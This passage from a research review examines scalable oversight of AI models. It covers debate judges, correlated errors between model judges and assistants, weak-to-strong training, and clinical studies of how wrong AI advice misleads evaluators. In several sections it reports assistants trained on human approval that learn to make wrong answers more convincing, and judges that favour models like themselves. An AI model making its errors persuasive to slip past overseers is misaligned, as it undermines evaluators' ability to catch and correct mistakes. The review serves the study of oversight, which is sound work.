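#### Does the gap or the judge's own ability matter?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of many different strengths act as both judges and debaters. They rated each model in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict who will win. In debates over questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong side. The judge's own ability therefore mattered more than how far the debaters surpassed it, perhaps because two equally capable debaters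 cancel each other out.

Two other question sets gave a similar result, while on a fourth neither side's ability made much difference. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. But Khan and colleagues found that when only one assistant argued, greater persuasiveness lowered a model judge's accuracy.

A judge can still be too weak for debate to help. From their fitted trends, Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time if the debaters were 400 Elo points above the original judge in general ability, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a 400-point gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. The estimate already assumes the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

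### Shared mistakes

A judge almost as accurate as the assistant may still miss most of its errors if the two tend to be wrong on the same questions. Developers train many models on similar data, so this is a serious possibility. The overlap can be measured in the same way as agreement between graders. Let *a* and *b* be the two models' accuracies, and count the questions that both get right or both get wrong. Then

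chance overlap = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

similarity = (observed overlap − chance overlap) ÷ (1 − chance overlap)

Goel and colleagues refined this older measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement and the models' confidence also matters.

Suppose an assistant answers 90 percent of two-option questions correctly, and a judge working alone answers 85 percent correctly. The judge's relative expertise is −5 points in every row of this table.

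| Similarity of their mistakes | Share of the assistant's errors on which the judge knows the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 19% |

A judge that is right 70 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, would answer correctly on 70 percent of the questions the assistant gets wrong. That makes it a more useful check than the more accurate judge in the last two rows.

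Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for today's models.

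Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Across nine judges and 39 graded models, the correlations between similarity and marks were 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. They compare this to affinity bias, recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. The pattern could arise without any preference, though, because a judge that shares a misconception will mark it as correct. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that models marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than those of other models.

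### Knowing the answer and finding the mistake

A model that can solve a problem may still be unable to show what is wrong with someone else's solution. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They told each model that the program was wrong and asked for an input that would make the program fail.

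The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a valid input for fewer than 9 percent of the programs. Its contest rating implies that it could have solved nearly half of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3 percent. Letting it run code didn't help, although it helped another model, DeepSeek-R1.

In Krumdick's experiment, giving the judges a correct reference answer greatly improved their judgments. The results may differ because some answers are easier to compare than others. A judge can check whether an accountant's final figure matches the reference, but two programs may look equally sound and differ only on a rare input.

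The 9 percent figure comes from a severe test, because the researchers chose programs that had passed many of the contest's checks, preferred those by expert programmers, and discarded any that random inputs could break. A judge that only has to accept or reject a program also has an easier task than one that must prove the program wrong. The result is evidence that solving and refuting are different skills, but it doesn't show how well today's models refute, because o3-mini, from early 2025, is far behind them.

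### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment on errors that pass from evaluator to assistant. They wanted to know what would happen if people had to train models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones, whose accuracy they treated as the ceiling. The measure of success is

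performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 78 and the ceiling 90, this measure is (78 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.6. If the student copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the errors, the measure would be 0.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. They recovered only about a tenth when they trained models to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train assistants.

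The measure doesn't show how often the student copies the supervisor's mistakes. In the example, the student could reach 78 percent by correctly answering all the questions the supervisor got right and 45 percent of those the supervisor got wrong, or 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. If the questions have two options, the student copies 55 percent of the supervisor's errors in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

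#### When students copy errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. A large model already knows a lot about the task, and a small model's mistakes may be hard for it to reproduce. Students copied more errors when they were trained longer. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples, as it began to fit the supervisor's wrong labels.

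One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. It did not help on every task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later analysis, also concludes that the student should not train too long on weak labels. It adds that the supervisor must be both accurate and well calibrated.

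Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2 percent, the students 82.5 and the ceiling models 86.3, so the students recovered about 46 percent of the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling models. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students answered 71.9 percent correctly. They got the other 28 percent wrong, although a model like them could learn the right answer.

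Some of the supervisors' knowledge also passed to the students. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students were right 42.2 percent of the time. The students gained more from training when their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, even after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. Similar mistakes thus appear to be a disadvantage in both judging and training, because the judge catches fewer errors and the student has less to learn.

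Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors.

### When a misled judge supplies the labels

The supervisors in these experiments labelled the examples without seeing the student's answers, so their mistakes did not come from the student, which often had the right answer when they were wrong. A judge that accepts the student's wrong answer, however, produces a label that matches the student's mistake. The student's answer then cannot correct the label, and rewarding the student's confidence would only strengthen the error. Kenton and colleagues raise the same concern about consultancy, which they say could amplify the assistant's mistakes if developers used it for training.

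The judge can become less useful even if the assistant improves. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the judge notices 10 of its 20 errors. If training on the judge's verdicts corrects those 10 and changes nothing else, the assistant is now right 90 percent of the time. But the judge misses all 10 remaining errors, so its accuracy on questions the assistant gets wrong has fallen from 50 percent to zero, even though the assistant hasn't tried to deceive anyone. If the assistant also learns to make its errors more convincing, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the number of errors the judge misses can grow.

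This example is hypothetical. Kenton and colleagues did not train any model on their judges' verdicts, and Burns and colleagues did not let the student's answers influence the labels.

Developers may also fail to notice the problem if they measure progress with the same judge. The share of answers that the judge passes is

pass rate = (share right × acceptance of right answers) + (share wrong × acceptance of wrong answers)

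If an assistant is right 60 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 95 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, the judge accepts 77 percent of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 70 percent of them, the overall acceptance rate rises to 85 percent although the assistant is no more accurate.

Anyone who knows the two acceptance rates can calculate the true 60 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates and notes that most existing methods either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes. But estimating the rates requires answers that someone has already checked, and the rates may change when the assistant changes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades,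 no correction of this kind can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. Correcting the average also doesn't show which answers the judge got wrong, so it can't fix the training labels.

### Human weaknesses that model judges do and don't share

Some reasons people follow wrong advice don't apply to models. A radiologist may accept a suggestion to save effort, but a model doesn't get tired or have free time to protect. The closest equivalent is the operator's budget, which limits how much computation goes into each verdict. But more reasoning doesn't always help. When Kenton and colleagues had judges reason step by step before deciding, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The researchers suspect that the judges paid more attention to their own weaker reasoning than to the debaters' arguments.

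Status has no direct equivalent either, since a model judge has no senior colleague to defer to and no reputation to defend. It also can't be sued or lose a licence, so it has none of the legal worries that two radiologists in the aneurysm study described. A developer can make a judge similarly cautious by penalising missed errors more than false alarms, but that caution comes from the developer's choice of penalties rather than from fear of blame.

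Models can still pick up human habits from their training. Judges trained on people's ratings inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those ratings, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Krumdick and colleagues cite studies in which the length, order and tone of answers swayed model judges. A model judge might therefore favour a confident answer because the people who supplied its training data did, even without sharing their motives.

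The causes that have more to do with knowledge than motive do apply to language model judges. A judge that can't answer a question has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to it, and a judge that shares the assistant's misconception has no basis for rejecting the resulting advice. Adding more judges may help less than adding more people would, because copies of one model tend to miss the same errors. Goel and colleagues warn that even panels of different models could lose their independence as the models' mistakes become more alike.

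## Does the clinical pattern carry over to oversight of stronger models?

None of the oversight experiments compared experts with novices checking the same model's answers. Most of the evidence on expertise comes from clinicians, and applying it to the oversight of stronger models takes an argument with five premises:

1. Wrong advice hurts less skilled clinicians more.
2. The cause is their skill relative to the assistant, and not their seniority, confidence or trust.
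3. The relation continues beyond the range that clinical researchers have studied, to settings where even the best evaluator is weaker than the assistant.
4. A stronger model's errors are like those of clinical software: honest and detectable, and not selected to look convincing.
5. The evaluator's task is alike, even though a clinician decides one case and an overseer may be supplying training labels or approving a whole system.

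### Which kind of harm the clinical studies support

The first premise is weakest if harm means a net loss of accuracy. In the eardrum and Barrett's oesophagus studies, wrong advice reduced the most experienced physicians' accuracy about as much as it reduced that of less experienced physicians.

It holds up better for aided accuracy on AI-wrong cases, the share of cases the assistant gets wrong in which the evaluator's final answer is right. In the eardrum study, the most experienced physicians still got about twice as many of these cases right as the students. Most of the other clinical comparisons point the same way, though the Barrett's study, which had four experts, does not.

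This second measure is also more useful for oversight. A hospital deciding whether to buy software wants to compare radiologists with and without it, so net loss is the right measure there. People overseeing a model that is better than they are at a task would rarely do the task without it. If they weren't there, someone would probably use its answers unchecked, so the right measure is how many of its errors they correct.

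### Skill relative to the assistant

A study with only one assistant can't separate the effect of relative expertise from the effect of the reader's own skill. Suppose the assistant is right 85 percent of the time, and three readers working alone are right 65, 75 and 90 percent of the time. Subtracting 85 from each score gives their relative expertise, which is −20, −10 and +5 points, and leaves the readers in the same order. Any pattern that fits relative expertise will therefore fit skill equally well. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same readers assistants of different quality, and the clinical studies that compared experience levels didn't do that.

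The cause may be self-doubt rather than a lack of either kind of skill. In the aneurysm study, the false outlines swayed mainly the residents, although without the software they had judged the same spots as well as the neuroradiologists had. The residents may have had good reason to doubt themselves, but nobody measured how skilled they thought they were.

If confidence protects senior clinicians from wrong advice, that protection may not carry over to oversight of stronger models. A neuroradiologist may resist software's wrong advice because long experience helps them recognize its mistakes, or simply because they are used to being right. Even a senior engineer has less reason for that kind of confidence when checking a model widely known to be better at the task.

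### Physicians who are weaker than the AI

On some clinical tasks, AI assistants are starting to outperform the people available to evaluate them. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a case step by step, as a doctor would. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

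Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI could then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied findings only in response to specific requests. If the file had no result for a test, the model made up one that fitted the case, so that a missing result wouldn't be a clue. Another language model scored the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and counted it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with that model on five.

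In that version, 21 general physicians with a median of 12 years' experience worked on the 56 most recent cases, without search engines or other outside help. They averaged 20 percent, and the best scored 41 percent. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 79 percent on the full set with a simple prompt. MAI-DxO, which has a single model play a panel of five doctors, raised that to as much as 85.5 percent.

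The comparison disadvantages the physicians because they were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and because the journal chooses its cases for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system raises false alarms, which experienced readers seem to resist better than other errors.

The main limitation for this question is that the physicians made their diagnoses without seeing the AI's, so the scores measure the difference in skill but not the effect of wrong advice. They do give a rough idea of how much a physician could add. If physicians with references were as likely to be right where the AI was wrong as they were elsewhere, they would be right and the AI wrong in about 6 percent of the hard cases (0.17 × 0.36) and, by the same calculation, about 9 percent of the emergency cases. The true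 figures are probably lower, since people and AI systems tend to fail on the same cases.

Microsoft will next test its diagnostic AI in the emergency department waiting rooms of a Boston hospital, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the plan is to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. That would show how often physicians are right when the AI is wrong. Measuring net loss requires both that rate and what the physicians would decide after seeing the AI's answer.

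Weaker evaluators can still improve on a stronger assistant. In *LungDiag*, a study of an AI system that diagnoses lung diseases from patient records, nine respiratory physicians and the system each diagnosed the same 110 patients. The study scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of given diagnoses that were right with the share of true diagnoses that were found. The system scored 0.745 for its first choice and the best physician scored 0.541, but physicians who had the system's help scored 0.834. They must have corrected a fair number of its errors. They may have been able to do so because the right disease was often among the system's top three choices, which scored 0.927, even when it wasn't first. The published scores don't separate the cases the system got right from those it got wrong, and these physicians were specialists working in their own field.

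An assistant can also outperform its evaluator on only part of a task. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a study in which language models were accurate on final diagnoses but did worse at listing the diseases a patient might have. A physician could therefore be worse than the model at reaching the final diagnosis but better at listing the possibilities that lead to it.

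### Two predictions for very weak evaluators

The floor effect suggests that the net loss from wrong advice will shrink as evaluators fall further behind the assistant, even though they find it harder to spot errors, because someone who knows very little has few right answers to lose. Oversight would then be ineffective, since the evaluator would approve nearly everything.

Both can be true. If wrong advice never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the net loss formula reduces to *u* × *s*, unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases times the switch rate. Suppose for illustration that people switch more the less they know, so that *s* = 1 − *u*. Then

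net loss = *u* × (1 − *u*)

share of the assistant's errors that get through = 1 − *u* × (1 − *s*) = 1 − *u*²

| Unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases | Switch rate | Net loss (points) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 36% |
| 60% | 40% | 24 | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 75% |
| 30% | 70% | 21 | 91% |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 99% |

Net loss rises and then falls, while the share of errors that get through keeps rising. The evaluator in the bottom row has a smaller net loss than the one in the top row but is almost useless as a check, so a developer who looked only at net loss would choose the wrong evaluator.

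The position of the peak depends on the invented switch rates, but the fall at the end doesn't, because net loss cannot exceed *u*.

The clinical studies mostly cover the upper and middle rows. The students in the eardrum study had among the lowest unaided scores, at 35 percent. The lay people whom Xu and colleagues tested scored even lower unaided, and the model's suggestions did not reduce their average accuracy on questions the model got wrong, which fits the second prediction.

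On two-option questions, an evaluator who knows nothing still guesses half of the answers right, and loses all 50 percentage points by copying an assistant that is wrong on all of them. This is the largest possible loss for anyone starting at 50 percent, even though the evaluator has lost only lucky guesses. Some of the loss among Recchia's participants, who scored barely above chance when they worked alone, may have been of this kind. Questions with many possible answers, such as an open-ended diagnosis, avoid most of this problem.

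So the third premise holds for the errors that get through and fails for net loss.

### Errors that training has selected

Developers usually train software such as an aneurysm detector on scans with known answers, so the training does not reward a false outline for fooling a radiologist. Training on human approval, however, rewards convincing mistakes, and Wen and colleagues found that it made wrong answers much harder to reject.

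This is a good reason to think that overseers will do worse than clinicians. Its effect on the gap between stronger and weaker overseers is less clear, and it could narrow that gap. Suppose half of an assistant's errors are crude and half are subtle. An expert catches 90 percent of the crude errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones, while a novice catches 40 percent and 5 percent. The expert then catches 55 percent of all errors and the novice about 23 percent. If training removes the crude errors and leaves the subtle ones, the expert catches 20 percent and the novice 5 percent. The expert's lead falls from about 32 points to 15 because most of the errors the expert used to catch were crude.

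Clinical errors can also be hard to spot. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, the wrong recommendations were off by a single category, and the least experienced pair still followed them more often. The difference between clinical use and oversight may also shrink over time. MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose language models, which developers usually train partly on people's approval, so doctors who use such systems may encounter the same kind of persuasive mistakes.

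### Cases, labels and whole systems

A radiologist who accepts a false alarm affects one patient, but an overseer's mistake can spread much further. When the overseer's verdicts become training labels, a strong model may still answer correctly despite some wrong labels, as GPT-4 did in the weak-to-strong experiments, but not when a label repeats the model's own mistake.

When an evaluator's verdicts decide whether a developer releases a system, accepting wrong answers affects users only if it lifts the system's score past the release threshold. Suppose a developer will release an assistant if an evaluator passes at least 90 percent of its answers, and the assistant is actually right 80 percent of the time. Two evaluators each accept 95 percent of right answers. The more expert one accepts 50 percent of wrong answers, so the assistant scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 percent and stays in development.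 The less expert one accepts 90 percent of wrong answers, so the assistant scores 94 percent and the developer releases a system that is wrong one time in five to every user.

One advantage of judging a system rather than a single case is that some mistakes cancel out. An evaluator who wrongly rejects about as many answers as they wrongly accept will count nearly the right number of correct answers, even if many of their individual verdicts are wrong. Evaluators who defer to the assistant lose this advantage because most of their mistakes are wrong acceptances.

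The fifth premise is therefore false as stated. But the differences mostly make an evaluator's deference more harmful, and they give little reason to think that weaker evaluators would defer less.

### Advantages that overseers may have

Overseers can often take longer than a radiologist with a queue of scans, and they can use better tools. Both should help, but the evidence so far is modest. References raised the physicians' score on Microsoft's hard cases from 22 to 36 percent, which was still 47 points below the AI's. Even with time for web research, Recchia's participants did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4.

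A developer can also combine several people's judgments. Harvard's *pooling doctors diagnoses could improve accuracy* describes a study that combined the diagnoses of several physicians or trainees into one ranked list. Individuals were right 62.5 percent of the time, pairs 75.1 percent and groups of nine 85.6 percent. The groups also outperformed specialists on cases in the specialists' own area.

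Whether majority voting works on a strong model's errors depends on how often each person is right about them. If nine people answer a two-option question independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 73 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 27 percent of the time, which is worse than one person answering alone. People who have all seen the same wrong advice may well be right less than half the time, as most of the readers in the clinical studies were. It would be safer to collect their answers before they see the assistant's.

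The most promising advantage is that some answers are easy to check. One patient in Microsoft's cases was hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The patient admitted to drinking hand sanitizer in response to a question from MAI-DxO, and a blood test supported the diagnosis. A physician who would never have thought of hand sanitizer could still have asked that question and ordered that test. A large difference in skill matters little in such a case because the evaluator doesn't have to rely on their own opinion of the diagnosis. They have only their own opinion to rely on when no decisive test exists, as with legal strategy or a long-range forecast.

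### The inference that survives and a way to test it

The clinical studies give reasonable support to the narrower claim that, among evaluators who see the same advice on the same cases and cannot check it independently, those who know less about the task will usually let more of the assistant's errors through. This doesn't imply that they will have the larger net loss, and it doesn't establish the size of the difference or that relative expertise causes it.

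An experiment could test the rest by varying the evaluator's skill, the assistant's skill and the correctness of the advice together. It would need cases with confirmed answers that nobody can look up, such as unpublished patient records with a proven diagnosis. The researchers would recruit evaluators at three levels, such as students, generalists and specialists, and measure everyone's skill on a separate set of cases to avoid regression to the mean. Each evaluator would work with one of three assistants, the strongest of which would be better than every specialist. Every case would appear with correct advice for some evaluators, wrong advice for others and no advice for the rest.

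Comparing evaluator-assistant pairs with the same skill gap can help separate the effect of relative expertise from that of the evaluator's own skill. For example, an evaluator who is right 60 percent of the time is ten points behind an assistant that is right 70 percent of the time, and an evaluator at 80 percent is ten points behind an assistant at 90 percent. If relative expertise matters, the two evaluators should switch answers at similar rates. If the evaluator's own skill matters instead, the stronger evaluator should switch less often, and giving either one a better assistant should make little difference.

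A better assistant makes mistakes that are harder to spot, so the researchers should plant some identical errors in all three assistants' advice and also let each assistant make its own. Another group could get errors that another model chose because they were persuasive, to test whether experts lose their advantage.

The experiment would need many evaluators and a lot of their time. Suppose each evaluator judges 20 AI-wrong cases with advice and 20 similar ones without it, and that people's true losses have a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in net loss between two groups, the experiment would need about 55 people in each, or roughly 500 for all nine combinations. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, each person would have to judge 200 cases to see 20 errors at their natural rate. At the 12 minutes per case that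 Microsoft's physicians took, that would take each person about 40 hours.

A much cheaper first version could use language models as the evaluators. Unlike the people in reader studies, a model keeps no memory of a case between sessions, so it can judge the case with and without the advice on the same day. The results would apply directly to models that grade other models. For human evaluators, they would mainly show which of the nine combinations are worth the 40 hours.

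## Whether training or calibrated deference narrows the gap

Hospitals and AI developers can try to protect evaluators from wrong advice by training them, or by helping them follow the assistant only when it is more likely to be right than they are. Either approach could improve every evaluator's decisions without narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger evaluators.

The gap in question is the difference between stronger and weaker evaluators in aided accuracy on AI-wrong cases. An intervention changes it by

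narrowing = weaker evaluators' gain on AI-wrong cases − stronger evaluators' gain on AI-wrong cases

A positive result is enough only if weaker evaluators also gain more correct answers on AI-wrong cases than they lose on AI-right ones. In the invented example from earlier, the novice with advice is right on 12 percent of AI-wrong cases and the expert with advice on 48 percent. A hospital could bring the novice within eight points of the expert by taking the novice's software away, since the novice gets 40 percent of these cases right without it. But the novice's accuracy on AI-right cases would then fall from 80 to 40 percent. If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, the novice's overall accuracy would drop by 33 points.

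To apply this test, researchers need to study weaker and stronger evaluators, with and without the intervention, and report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Very few experiments do all of this.

### Teaching the subject

One possible remedy is to train weak evaluators in the task. The clinical comparisons of students with physicians suggest that this could work, but training was not randomly assigned in those comparisons.

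In an experiment led by Orson Xu of Columbia University and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to its wrong advice noticeably more. Medical students have clinical knowledge but little time in practice, so classroom teaching alone may not give the protection that experienced physicians have.

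Better subject knowledge raises unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases, but it helps only if the evaluator keeps the correct answers after seeing the advice. Suppose a course raises the novice's unaided accuracy on these cases from 40 to 60 percent, but the novice still switches away from 70 percent of correct answers. Aided accuracy rises only from 12 to 18 percent, and net loss grows from 28 to 42 points. If the course also lowers the novice's switch rate to the expert's 40 percent, aided accuracy reaches 36 percent.

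In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind paid people online to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. They ran several rounds with the same pool of raters, who became more practised. Without AI help, raters were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first round and 82.7 percent in the last.

More skilled raters could still do worse with an AI fact-checker than without it. On the sentences that the fact-checker was least sure of, unaided raters in the last round were right 74.1 percent of the time, while raters who saw its full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right 70.0 percent of the time. In an earlier round, when unaided accuracy on these sentences was 67.3 percent, the same display had made no significant difference. The display may have become harmful because raters were right more often on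 their own, which left more correct answers that the AI could change to wrong ones. However, these figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and the people who took part in the last round may have been better raters to begin with.

### Teaching people about AI

Another kind of training teaches people how AI systems work and fail instead of teaching the subject itself. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

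Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and the group given the errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

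These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, participants offered wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on them than the comparison group, which had correct advice on the same cases. This figure is therefore the gap between right and wrong advice, not the net loss compared with having no advice. The gap was probably larger among participants who consulted ChatGPT, since only about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors.

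The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The reported loss is also an average over all the physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped weaker ones more.

Warnings alone seem to do little. Jain and colleagues warned raters beforehand that the AI fact-checker made mistakes, and repeated the warning beside its output. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong.

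A more specific lesson may work better than a general warning. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment in which a short session taught people that a model's accuracy can vary between kinds of data. Afterwards, they relied less on the model for cases unlike those it had learned from. A general warning gives people a reason to trust the assistant less everywhere, including where it is right. To reject wrong advice without also rejecting good advice, they have to know where the assistant tends to fail.

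### Practice on the AI's errors

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people where an AI fails. An algorithm compared past answers by people and by the AI to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, for example as uncongested highways at night.

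In each lesson, the learner judged one example from a group, saw the AI's answer, and found out whether their own answer and the AI's were right. The learner then read the description of the group, the accuracy of people and the AI on it, and advice on whether to use the AI's answer there. At the end, learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested these lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

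| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped on the task where people were about as good as the AI and had no effect on the one where they were 20 points worse. If the same pattern held among people doing a single task, such lessons would widen the gap. But the two tasks differed in other ways. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to doubt it. The averages also combine stronger with weaker participants, and cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether the lessons widen the gap.

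Learners also have to generalise from the examples. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, learners had to work out for themselves where the AI failed. Only half described those areas correctly, and that half did significantly better than the rest. If people who know the subject are better at spotting such patterns, practice on errors could help them more than the novices who need it most, though this is conjecture.

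#### Feedback without lessons

People can see many outcomes that contradict an AI and still learn little from them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with a rare invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

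The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
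|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the "high" label and 17 of the 30 with the "low" label. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recoveries among treated patients only. The difference in treatment can't explain the results of the second experiment, because about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did.

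Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them the AI was experimental, and clinical training teaches doctors to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. Still, the physicians gave their ratings after seeing 60 outcomes, and an ideal learner would have rated the two groups about equally.

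An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public gave similar results. This is weak evidence that medical expertise offers no protection, because the disease was invented and a physician's expertise was of little use on it. Every participant also received the feedback, so the experiments don't show whether it reduced deference, or for whom.

The results may differ from those of Mozannar's lessons because the feedback was less clear. Mozannar's learners found out after each example whether the AI was right. The physicians saw labels that only marked a patient as *likely* to respond. A single recovery can't refute such a label, so they had to track rates over dozens of patients. Evaluators of medical or policy advice will often face the same difficulty.

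Seeing errors can also make people trust an assistant too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system fail, even though it was performing about as well as they should have expected.

#### People who misjudge their own skill

He et al. used a practice tutorial to correct people's views of their own ability. In their experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with an AI's help. Some also took the tutorial, which gave them the correct answers and explained why their own wrong choices were wrong.

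People who overrated their own performance relied on the AI too little. The tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate and seemed to improve their reliance on the AI and their performance, but the latter two improvements were not statistically significant. People who had underrated themselves used the AI significantly worse after the tutorial and got fewer questions right. He and colleagues suggest that learning their real ability may have made them wrongly believe they were better than the AI.

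Weak performers are the ones who tend to overrate themselves, so such a tutorial might bring them closer to strong performers overall. But it might not protect them from wrong advice. Their main mistake was to reject good advice, and correcting that means following the AI more, which would do harm when the AI is wrong. He and colleagues also grouped people by how they misjudged their skill, not by the skill itself.

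### Explanations

Evaluators who can see an assistant's reasoning might find the flaw in it, depending on what they already know. In Orson Xu's experiment, explanations from a language model raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady under the same kind of wrong advice, so the explained advice widened the gap. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against their own knowledge, while the explanation itself can help convince less experienced people.

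If both figures are percentage points, lay people would still gain overall from the explained advice whenever the AI is right more than 62 percent of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)).

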